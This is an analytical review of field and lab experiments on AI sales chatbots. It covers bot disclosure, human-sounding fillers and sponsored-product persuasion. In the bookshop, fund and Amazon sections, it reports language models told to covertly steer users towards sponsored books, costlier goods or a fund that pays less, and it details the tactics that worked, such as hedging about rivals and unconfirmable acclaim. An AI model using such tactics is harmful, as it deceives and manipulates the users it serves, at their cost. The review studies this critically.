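Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to six kinds of sales call. Inexperienced workers made one kind, proficient workers made another, and a chatbot made the other four, which differed in whether and when the customer learned that the caller was a machine. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a release from the journal's publisher, customers learned this at the start, after the conversation, after a purchase, or not at all.

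The calls offered a 24-hour loan renewal promotion, according to Sisodiya's *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset* (2025), a student's analysis of the data. The calls were highly structured, and the experiment predates commercial language models, so the bot was almost certainly a scripted system.

When nobody told customers they were talking to a bot, it sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%, which implies that it sold about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced worker (4 × 0.203).

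The bot's tie with proficient workers is less impressive than it sounds, because a highly structured call leaves a good salesperson little room to ask why a customer is hesitating and deal with the reason. Inexperienced workers also made structured calls and sold far less, so delivery must have mattered a great deal, and a bot delivers its lines equally smoothly every time.

### Why disclosure cost so many sales

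Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. Luo and colleagues conclude that these customers bought less because they thought the bot knew less and had less empathy. They call this a subjective perception, since the same bot did as well as proficient workers when customers did not know what it was. According to Sisodiya, the evidence came from an analysis of the recordings and from surveys after the calls that asked how customers saw the caller. In the recordings, the undisclosed bot came across as no less knowledgeable or empathetic than proficient staff. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), Luo said that people have always been wary of robots and mentioned the Terminator films.

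This is good evidence that the bot was competent at the call, but weaker evidence that customers were wrong to hang up. People often hear out a human caller because it feels rude not to, and few feel they owe a machine the same courtesy. Some of the lost sales may therefore have been loans customers would have accepted partly out of politeness. If so, the undisclosed bot sold more by exploiting a social habit, which would count as manipulation even though the call's purpose was obvious. The experiment did not test this explanation against the one Luo and colleagues prefer.

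A higher purchase rate does not show that borrowers were better off, because a renewed loan may not suit the person who takes it. Luo told INFORMS that chatbots increase consumer welfare because savings on labour make the product cheaper, but that depends on the lender passing the savings on.

Disclosure reduced sales less when it came late, which the abstract of *Frontiers* presents as good news for companies. But customers who learn about the bot after they have decided cannot take it into account, so laws such as California's, which requires some sales bots to identify themselves, would serve little purpose if the notice could wait until after the sale. Disclosure also reduced sales less among customers who had used AI before, which suggests that the effect might shrink as more people use it.

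### A bot that says "uh"

A later experiment tested disclosure together with a way of making a bot sound human. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to receive calls from the voice bot of YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. The calls took place in 2022 or earlier. The bot named a route, asked whether the driver could take the load, and checked whether the truck was empty.

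The seven sample calls that Xu and colleagues published show how scripted the bot was. In five of them, the driver asked about the price, and each time the bot replied that someone would discuss it later. When another driver turned out to no longer run the route, the bot asked where the truck was and when it would next be free, and said "Huh" to change the subject.

One group of drivers heard the plain bot, which did not disclose that it was AI. The others heard a bot that introduced itself as AI, used interjections such as "super" and "mm-hmm", used fillers such as "that, uh", or combined these features. The table gives the difference from the plain bot in percentage points. The last column is the share of drivers who indicated they would accept the load.

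| Version of the bot | Responded | Intended to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed as AI | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure made drivers less likely to respond, but had no detectable effect on how many were willing to take the load. Perhaps most of the drivers it put off would have refused anyway. A driver looking for work also has more reason to stay on the line with a machine than a borrower who did not ask for the call.

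The fillers helped the platform more than disclosure hurt it. A bot doesn't need to pause to think, so its "uh" imitates a person thinking. Xu and colleagues suggest that such features increase trust, and found that drivers gave more information to the bots that used them. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, say one reason people need to know when they are talking to an AI is that they may otherwise share sensitive information they would have kept to themselves.

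Disclosure may not fully offset the effect of a human-sounding voice. In the sample call with all three features, the bot introduced itself as "an AI customer service" but said "I am the dispatcher" in its next turn. A driver who missed the first phrase could easily have taken the bot for a person.

The platform has since adopted the human-sounding features. Among 572 drivers whom the bot called both before and after the change, the response rate rose by 6.8 percentage points and the intention to accept by 12.4. This comparison had no control group, so other changes at the fast-growing company may explain part of the rise.

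### Whether people still mind

The truck drivers' milder reaction does not show that attitudes softened between the two studies, because the requests made in the calls were very different. A fair test would be to repeat the loan calls today, but nobody appears to have published one.

The most recent figures come from a company selling its own product. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a trial of Javo, a language model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. On 20 websites with staffed live chat, software randomly assigned visitors to the site's own staff, to an AI or to no chat. Javo's greeting identified it as an AI. Of the visitors who sent Javo at least one message, 11.26% bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to staff. Satisfaction scores out of 5 were 4.42 for Javo and 4.43 for staff.

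If this is right, a chat assistant loses very little by openly disclosing that it is a machine once the conversation has begun. But visitors saw Javo's greeting before they typed anything, so people who dislike talking to machines could ignore it, and the 11.26% doesn't include those who did. The visitors had also come to the website themselves, whereas the lender phoned the borrowers.

The paper itself warrants caution. Benjamin Tannenbaum founded the company that operates Javo, and no independent statistician reviewed the analysis. The plan allowed Javo to fall up to 10% short of human staff and still count as no worse, but the results use a 7% margin without explaining the change. The paper also came out before the 30 days set aside for counting refunds had ended, so its revenue figures are less reliable than its count of purchases.

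Disclosure can even help in some settings. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, a working paper, found that people responded better to advertisements when they knew ChatGPT had helped to write them. However, reading an advertisement is very different from talking to a salesperson. Overall, the evidence suggests that disclosure does less damage when customers have a question or want what the bot offers. It is still unknown whether people have become more willing to buy from a machine that phones them.

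### A generative chatbot for shoppers' questions

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to tasks ranging from search to disputed payments. The largest effect came from a chatbot that answered pre-purchase questions about things such as features, price, availability and delivery. It worked around the clock and in many languages.

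The main comparison ran in September and October 2023 and involved 44,614 shoppers who had asked about products the platform itself sold. Two-thirds got the chatbot. The rest got the usual automatic notice that no customer service was available.

Sales per shopper were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, and the share of shoppers who bought anything was 21.7% higher. The average buyer did not spend significantly more. The sales estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 28%.

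An automatic notice is a weak baseline, and shoppers who find nobody available may leave in annoyance. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human staff, and with a combination in which staff took over questions the chatbot could not resolve. The approximate levels below are calculated from the differences they report.

| Who answered | Sales per shopper | Shoppers who bought |
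| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (automatic notice) | $1.69 | 6.0% |
| Human staff | $1.89 | 7.4% |
| Generative chatbot | $1.96 | 7.3% |
| Chatbot, then staff if needed | $2.11 | 7.8% |

Human replies increased the share of buyers by about 23% over the notice, slightly more than the chatbot's 21.7%. So most of the chatbot's effect probably came from customers getting an answer at all. The chatbot could answer everybody, whereas the platform had too few staff to answer questions before a purchase and kept them for customers who had already bought something.

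The chatbot and human staff did not differ significantly on either measure. The data are compatible with the chatbot selling anywhere from 6% less to 14% more than staff, so the two were not necessarily equal. The combination sold 11.5% more than staff alone, but that result was only marginally significant.

### Whether the shoppers benefited

If the chatbot had talked people into bad purchases, some buyers should have returned the goods or left poor ratings. Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year and found no significant increase. The share of four- and five-star ratings was 4.5% higher in the chatbot group, though this difference was again only marginally significant.

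These results count against widespread deception, but they would miss milder harm. The average order was about $27, and many buyers will keep a disappointing $27 item rather than post it to another country. Ratings are voluntary. A buyer can also be happy with a product without ever learning that a better one was available for the same price, like the customer who bought the house-brand boots.

The chatbot could have increased sales by giving shoppers facts they needed, such as that a lamp works on their country's voltage, or by making the lamp sound more attractive without telling them anything useful. In both cases more people buy, and the amount each buyer spends need not change. Returns might have helped to distinguish the two, but only if persuasion had led people to buy things they regretted enough to send back.

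Fang and colleagues could not see what the chatbot had written because the platform did not share any transcripts, citing confidentiality and consumer privacy. They state that they cannot separate information from persuasion with their data.

Transcripts alone might not settle the question either. Tannenbaum used software to label the Javo conversations and found that Javo asked about needs before its first recommendation in 82% of them, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, the general-purpose model it competed against on the same sites. But Javo also resolved customers' objections more often, in 60% of conversations against 39%. Javo sold more, but because it did both things more often, the labels cannot show which one produced the sales. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning shoppers to a chatbot that only answers factual questions or to one that may also recommend and argue.

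Javo's developers trained it on pairs of replies from similar points in past conversations. It learned to prefer replies that came before progress towards a sale, such as a booking, over replies that came before the customer stalled or left. This training rewards useful answers and clever persuasion equally, as long as both lead towards a sale. The developers also trained Javo separately not to invent discounts or make unsupported claims, and auditors found pressure tactics such as false scarcity in only 0.01% of its turns. But the auditors did not check for true statements that leave out a better product.

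Two of the platform's other experiments suggest that AI can raise sales by informing shoppers rather than persuading them. In one, a language model rewrote search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish to match the catalogue better, and sales rose by 2.9%. Shoppers saw different products but no new sales text. In the other, AI-written product descriptions increased sales by 6.5% for products whose existing description had fewer than 50 words and had no significant effect on the rest. If polished writing had caused the increase, products with longer descriptions should have benefited too. Returns also fell by 3.9% in the description experiment. A chatbot differs from these tools because it can respond to a shopper's doubts, but the results make it more plausible that many of the chatbot's extra sales came from answering real questions.

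Across the platform's experiments, gains were largest among people who had bought little there before. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the trouble new customers have finding and judging products. The pattern is also consistent with persuasion, because people with little experience of a shop are less able to tell when its recommendations are one-sided.

Two of the five authors, Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan, consulted for the platform during the project, and a third, Kaifu Zhang, was an employee. The platform's managers chose which uses of AI to test. But the experiments were randomised and very large, and the paper reports one that failed, in which AI-written titles for Google advertisements had no significant effect and the estimate was negative. The ties are more worrying for the question of persuasion than for the sales figures, because the platform decided not to let outsiders see the conversations.

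### The missing comparison

No published field trial seems to have randomly assigned customers to a scripted or a generative seller while keeping everything else the same. Javo was compared with another language model, human staff and no chat. The closest equivalent is the trial of Woebot's scripted and generative versions, which did not involve selling.

The two experiments' results are not directly comparable. The loan bot's fourfold advantage was over inexperienced staff, while the retail chatbot's 16.3% advantage was over an automatic notice. The loan bot phoned people about one product, and the retail chatbot answered shoppers' questions about thousands of products when they contacted it. Both bots matched human staff, but matching staff who make structured calls is a different standard from matching staff who answer whatever shoppers ask.

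A generative seller would probably have its greatest advantage where customers ask questions the script doesn't cover. YunYou's drivers wanted to know the price, and a language model with access to it could have answered or even negotiated. For a short renewal offer that mostly needs a yes or no, a script may do just as well, and the lender can check every word in advance.

### How often shoppers turn suggestions down

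Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggested. This is weak evidence that shoppers resist steering, because they can reject most suggestions and still buy from the assistant's list. Someone who looks at five suggested pairs of boots and buys one has rejected 80% of the suggestions.

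Bad suggestions can drive people away. In a survey of 2,000 British and American consumers for Nosto, which sells shopping software, 69% of those who had received irrelevant suggestions had given up on an assistant and searched elsewhere. Home of Direct Commerce's headline, *7 in 10 consumers give up on AI shopping tools*, wrongly applies this figure to consumers in general. In Gartner's (2026) survey of 322 US consumers, only 31% would let AI narrow down their choices of household supplies, and 28% their choices of personal electronics.

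Other shoppers follow the advice and regret it, according to a SmartCustomer survey reported in *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026). People can reject a plainly irrelevant suggestion, but one that fits the request and favours the seller is much harder to notice. Even a warning may not be enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), more than half of participants chose a sponsored product after learning that the chatbot would promote some.

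## The bookshop experiment: a chatbot promotes sponsored products

The retail platform never released its chatbot's messages, so outsiders could not tell whether it had informed shoppers or talked them into buying. Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University avoided this problem by building their own online bookshop. Their software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, and in some versions of the shop a chatbot tried to sell those books. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports that 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page.

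Because books were marked as sponsored at random, the sponsored ones were on average no better than the others and no closer to what people had asked for. Without any promotion, about 20% of people would therefore have chosen a sponsored book.

### Five versions of one shop

The 2,012 participants lived in the United States and read e-books at least one or two days a week. About three-quarters of them used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it after the study. After the experiment, the researchers found that they could not deliver the books and paid participants the price in cash instead.

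Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- Search: a search box returned pages of ten books, with two unlabelled sponsored books at the top of each page.
- Neutral chat: a language model searched the catalogue and displayed five books in a row that the participant could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, but every book had its ordinary catalogue description, and the system prompt told the model to ignore sponsorship.
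- Persuasive chat: the layout was the same, but the model wrote its own description of each book. Its system prompt told it to "strongly nudge the user" towards sponsored books and never to mention sponsorship or its own aim.
- Labelled chat: the model had the same instruction to persuade, but participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
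- Concealed chat: besides persuading, the model had to avoid raising suspicion and keep its descriptions of all the books to a similar length.

Each of five models handled a fifth of the conversations: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. The search, neutral and persuasive versions ran in January 2026, and the labelled and concealed versions ran two weeks later with new participants.

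### How many people the chatbot won over

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Won over, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 22.4% | – |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | – |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 47% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39% |
| Concealed chat | 40.7% | 19% |

The last column is a calculation from the published rates. In the neutral chat, 73.2% of people chose a book that was not sponsored. The persuasive chat reduced that share by 34.4 percentage points, so it changed the choice of at least 47% of the people who would otherwise have picked something else:

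(61.2 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 0.47

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the persuasive chat nearly tripled the search page's rate of sponsored choices. That ratio is high partly because paid placement hardly worked on the search page, where the rate of 22.4% was not significantly above chance. Placement may work better in a real shop, where a hurried customer takes the first acceptable result. The 34-point gap between the two chats is a better measure of what the persuasion added.

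All five models could persuade people to choose sponsored books. In the persuasive chat, the share who chose one ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with about 80 people per model in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The results are weaker evidence of how readily these models would deceive customers for an ordinary shop. In the persuasive and concealed versions, the system prompt told the model that participants had agreed to be deceived as part of a study, which was true but which a shop could not honestly say. However, the prompt for the labelled chat did not include this assurance, and the models there used nearly the same tactics.

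### How the models sold books

The researchers sorted the models' sales talk into eleven tactics, six that made a book more attractive and five that made it less attractive. Three newer language models checked every description for each tactic, and a tactic counted only if all three found it. On a test sample of 75 descriptions, the three models' labels closely matched those of two human readers.

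The table covers the persuasive chat. The gap is the percentage-point difference between how often a tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and in descriptions of competing books.

| Tactic | Used more for | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superlatives and emotional praise | Sponsored books | 96 |
| Linking the book to tastes the user had mentioned | Sponsored books | 65 |
| Claims of acclaim that the catalogue could not confirm | Sponsored books | 43 |
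| Popularity as a reason to read | Sponsored books | 33 |
| Claims that the catalogue showed to be false | Sponsored books | 3 |
| Hedging, such as a warning about slow pacing | Rival books | 55 |
| Flat description that gives no reason to be interested | Rival books | 42 |

Salvi and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with users choosing a sponsored book, using all three versions in which the model tried to persuade. Hedging had the strongest association. Users were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about every rival and never about the sponsored book than when it treated them all alike. The corresponding differences were 18.9 points for describing rivals flatly and 11.8 points for linking the sponsored book to the user's tastes. Praise had no detectable association with users' choices.

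Praise may still be effective, but the experiment couldn't test this because the models praised nearly every sponsored book and almost no rivals. There were too few conversations without this imbalance for a comparison.

Hedging may also look more effective than it is, because the models decided when to use it. Suppose someone asks for a slow-burning romance and the sponsored book happens to be the only one of the five that fits. The model can then truthfully warn that the other four don't fit, but the user would probably have chosen the sponsored book anyway. To find out whether hedging causes sales, researchers would have to instruct models at random to hedge or not.

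Still, hedging plausibly works. Customers expect a shop to praise its goods, but they have little reason to suspect it of talking down four books out of five, so a caveat sounds honest to them.

Sponsored books also got longer descriptions, by an average of 67 words in the persuasive chat, and the language was more confident and slightly less analytical than in descriptions of rival books. Facts seem to matter more when a chatbot disputes a belief. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about equally in every version except one, in which the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Choosing a novel is largely a matter of taste, so a seller has fewer facts to argue from and more room to persuade through tone.

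In the concealed chat, the gap shrank from 42 points to 8 for flat descriptions, from 55 to 38 for hedging, and from 65 to 33 for personal links. Salvi and colleagues say the models suppressed these tactics to avoid notice. But the prompt also required descriptions of similar length, which makes it hard to dismiss a rival product in one dull line.

Together, the differences in tactics and language statistically account for more than 90% of the drop in sponsored choices between the persuasive and concealed chats. A shop that had to describe all its products with equal care might therefore steer customers less, but it could still steer some. Even with the concealed chat, about a fifth of the people who would otherwise have chosen another book chose a sponsored one.

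### Whether a script could do the same

Moving from a search page to a neutral chat raised the share of sponsored choices by only 4.4 points, which was not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that most of the increase in sponsored choices came from the models' persuasion, not the conversational format. Similarly, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a side shifted people's political views, while conversations that only gave information had no detectable effect.

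The bookshop experiment's conclusion is probably right, but the persuasive chat differed from the neutral one in two ways. The model was told to promote sponsored books, and it also wrote the descriptions, which it needed to carry out that instruction. A version in which the model wrote descriptions without being told which books were sponsored would have separated the effects of these changes. It would probably have scored close to the neutral chat, because nothing would have steered the model towards the sponsored books.

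None of the five versions was a scripted chatbot, so the experiment cannot show that generative systems steer people better than scripts do. A script could copy much of what the models did. The shop could store two descriptions of every book, one enthusiastic and one dull with a caveat, and show the enthusiastic one when the book was sponsored and the dull one otherwise. The stored descriptions would reproduce the hedging and flat description, which had the strongest associations with success, without a language model in the conversation. Only the links to a customer's tastes depend on what the customer has just typed.

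Salvi and colleagues could have measured this by putting slanted, prewritten descriptions on the search page. If most of the 34-point gap had appeared there too, the danger would come mainly from slanted text and much less from conversation. An auditor could still expose the script more easily, by comparing the two stored descriptions of a book.

### Why the labels did so little

Participants chose sponsored products 61.2% of the time without the "Sponsored" labels and warning, and 55.5% of the time with them. The researchers had predicted a clear fall, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels and warning might help somewhat. The two groups were also recruited two weeks apart. Even if the share had fallen by 15 points, it would still have been far higher than in the neutral chat.

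After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books the shop had seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of a participant's picks that were actually sponsored, averaged over all participants, with those who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| Version | Noticed bias | Correct picks among those who noticed | Detection score |
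| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed chat | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

More than three-quarters of people in the persuasive chat noticed no bias, though those who did could usually name the sponsored books. People in the concealed chat were not significantly more likely to report bias than users of the search page, where the promotion had barely worked.

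The score for the labelled chat is harder to interpret. About 60% of its users said they had noticed no bias, although the chat showed them a warning and labels. Some may have overlooked both, while others may have known which books the shop was promoting but not considered open promotion a form of bias. In the second case, the score underestimates what users knew. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments.

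The models sometimes weakened the label further by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. The label also identifies only the sponsored product, so customers can't tell from it that the chatbot describes the competing products less favorably. A customer who is skeptical of the praise for the sponsored book may still believe the caveats about the other four.

These results concern one kind of disclosure. Everyone in the chat versions already knew they were talking to an AI, and disclosing that had eliminated most of the loan bot's sales. Other kinds of warning may work better. *Whale You Go Green* (2026) cites research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when shown a just-in-time warning. A short lesson about AI gave people some protection in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026),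 though political arguments may be easier to recognise than slanted descriptions of novels.

### A book or a dollar

To find out how much people valued their choices, the researchers offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. In a pilot that offered two dollars, nearly everyone had taken the money.

Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants kept the book instead of taking the money, depending on the version, and none of the differences was significant. People who used the persuasive chat kept their books at least as often as people who used search (37.6% against 33.1%), and were about as confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models really convinced people, because anyone talked into a book they didn't want should have been quick to take the money.

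The test is some evidence that the chatbot didn't push people into books they disliked. But it compares the sponsored book with a dollar, while the harm from steering depends on how that book compares with the one they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a reader would pay $3 for the sponsored book and $5 for another on the list. If the chatbot steers them to the sponsored book, they will keep it when offered a dollar, but they have lost $2 of value. Losses like this are likely, because a random book from a list of five will usually suit a reader less well than their favourite.

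Participants also had little at stake. Nearly two-thirds accepted the offer of a dollar in place of their book, although the cheapest title in the catalogue cost $2.99. Some may have preferred money now to a book that could take a month to arrive. People may be easy to steer when they hardly care about the outcome, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. Someone spending their own money on a laptop would probably check a few reviews, which is one reason to look separately at experiments on financial advice and sponsored flights.

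The researchers then explained the experiment, showed participants which books were sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three versions with a persuasive model. Most people had already taken the dollar, so the drop was larger as a share of those who had kept their book. In the persuasive chat, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, now gave it up, while five people switched from the dollar to the book.

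Part of this reaction was to sponsorship in general, since the share also fell by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, where the model had not promoted anything. The 1.2-point fall on the search page was not significant. People who had seen the labels reacted as strongly as people who had not, so they must have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels, or been more bothered by how it was worded. Even so, most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

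### Which versions manipulated people

The persuasive and concealed chats both count as manipulation because the model was instructed not to reveal that it was promoting certain books, and participants had good reason to think it was trying to find them a good one. The promotion was better hidden in the concealed chat, which steered fewer people than the persuasive chat did.

The labelled chat is harder to judge because it disclosed the promotion. Some of what the chatbot wrote was rational persuasion. If a user asks for a slow-burning romance and the sponsored book is one, saying so gives them a reason they can weigh.

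But the labelled chat also described books as acclaimed when this could not be confirmed from the catalogue, and it applied caveats mainly to unsponsored books. Users could see from the label that the chat aimed to sell one book, but not that its choice of caveats depended on sponsorship, so it still manipulated them to some extent.

The search page and the neutral chat are mild cases. Both put sponsored books first without telling the customer, who would naturally assume that the order reflected their request. The model in the neutral chat had no instruction to promote anything. The shop's operators steered customers by arranging the row of books, much as they could have done with a scripted system.

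### Other experiments with shoppers

An earlier experiment found a similar effect with an older model. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then chose between two products in an imaginary purchase. The assistant, which was instructed not to lie, asked about their preferences and subtly steered them towards one product. About 36% of participants would have changed their choice if the assistant had steered them the other way.

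That figure compares two opposite pushes, while the bookshop figures compare a push with no push. If the GPT-4 assistant's two pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18% of people. This is close to the 14-point difference between the concealed and neutral chats, although the tasks were quite different.

About 61% of participants noticed the steering in the earlier experiment, compared with 14.6% in the concealed chat. It is easier to notice an assistant promoting one product when there are only two. Werner and colleagues also asked whether the assistant had tried to influence the choice, which is a broader question than whether its recommendations were biased. The steering had a smaller but still significant effect on people who noticed it.

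Zac and Gal (2026) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. Some participants used ordinary online search. Others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a customised ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget. People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched, and the customised version raised spending the most, by just over €1 on average.

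In one conversation about a black T-shirt, a chatbot suggested that a more expensive one might last longer and added, "Trust me, it might save you in the long run!" The chatbot presented this as a reason to spend more, but the user had no evidence that the more expensive shirt would last longer. Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference in Amazon ratings between the products the groups bought, and concluded that the chatbots raised spending without improving quality. However, ratings are a rough guide to quality, because buyers usually write them too early to know how long a shirt lasts.

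Shoppers also spent more with standard ChatGPT and Gemini, even though nobody had told those chatbots to sell anything. The chatbots tended to recommend established brands, which often cost more, whereas Amazon's own search favours best-sellers. The bookshop experiment could not have revealed a bias like this, because its sponsored books were chosen at random and its neutral chat displayed whatever the catalogue search returned. A shop may therefore need to check what its chatbot recommends even if it has given the chatbot no sales target.

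Participants who used the chatbots trusted them less than others trusted ordinary search. They also found the task harder, but they still spent more. General distrust of AI does not seem enough to protect a shopper. Software might help, since Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing in the conversations with moderate accuracy.

### Covert and open persuasion

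In the bookshop, the labelled chat led 55.5% of people to a sponsored book and the concealed chat led 40.7%, although hidden persuasion might seem harder to resist. The researchers ran these two versions at the same time and assigned people to them at random, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between labelled and unlabelled persuasion. A model that must avoid suspicion has to give up some of its most effective tactics, and this reduced the shop's sales more than the labels did.

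The same pattern was much stronger in politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

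Covert steering probably worked better in the bookshop because participants had asked for a recommendation and had to choose a book within minutes, often from titles they did not know. The political chatbot could not steer people until its subject came up, and then it had to argue against an opinion the person already held.

The two effect sizes also can't be compared directly, because one experiment counted choices and the other measured attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on what they did.

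Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their argument is less reassuring about shopping, because a customer who asks a shop's assistant what to buy has started that conversation voluntarily and given the assistant an immediate chance to bring up its products.

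## Funds and flights: advice when interests conflict

Tastes in novels differ, so the bookshop experiment can't show that a reader chose the wrong one. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* by offering people two investment funds, one of which was certain to pay less. Many chose the worse fund after a chatbot recommended it. Another team tested how often language models would recommend an overpriced flight on behalf of a booking site. In both cases, the deployer gains from advice that costs the user money. Advertising in chatbots can create the same conflict.

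### Two funds, one always better

The fund experiment ran online in April and May 2026. Investors received 100 units of play money in each of six periods. They first decided how much of it, from 15 to 100 units, to pay into an index fund every period. The rest earned no interest. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

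For someone who pays in x units per period, the result is:

final value = (x − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Growth is the same for both funds, so the fees alone decide which is better:

| Payment per period | Fund A | Fund B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 |

Fund A is better for payments of up to 66 units, and Fund B is better from 67. At any given payment, the worse fund pays less whether the index rises or falls, so no investor has a reason to choose it, however cautious or bold. If more people choose the worse fund after talking to a chatbot, the increase therefore measures over-reliance without being distorted by their attitudes to risk.

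### What the advisers achieved

Of the investors, 300 got no advice and 1,200 talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Software randomly picked the fund the chatbot would promote. The system prompt told the model to "subtly steer" undecided investors towards that fund, never to admit that it was committed to one, and to do no calculations unless the investor asked for a simple one. The instructions were the same whether that fund was better or worse. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 tests.

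Half of these investors saw a neutral "AI advisor". The other half learned that their bank provided the advisor and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. A further 600 investors chatted with another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned fund, and 200 chatted on the same terms with people who listed their job as financial adviser.

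Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each adviser.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It must therefore have corrected at least 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen wrongly (23.6 / 36.3) and misled at least 46% of those who would have chosen correctly (29.3 / 63.7).

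Both versions of the chatbot influenced people significantly more than ordinary participants did. The comparison with professionals is less certain because that group was small. When promoting the worse fund, professionals did not differ significantly from the chatbots.

### Why the same trust helped and harmed

Each fund has one attractive fee, so an adviser can make a true and plausible case for either. Investors who can't work out which fee matters more have to decide whether to trust the adviser, and those who trusted the chatbot chose whichever fund it promoted. If the chatbot promotes each fund half the time, about 61% of investors choose correctly, slightly fewer than with no advice. The advice helped only when the fund the chatbot was assigned to promote suited the investor.

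Investors had some sense of the difference, rating their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. This gap may help a firm that compares thousands of ratings, but it is of little use to a single investor.

Telling investors about the bank's bonus had no detectable effect. However, they did not learn which fund earned the bank the bonus, so a suspicious investor couldn't tell whether to avoid the fund the chatbot recommended. A more specific notice might work better, although the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop had no clear effect either.

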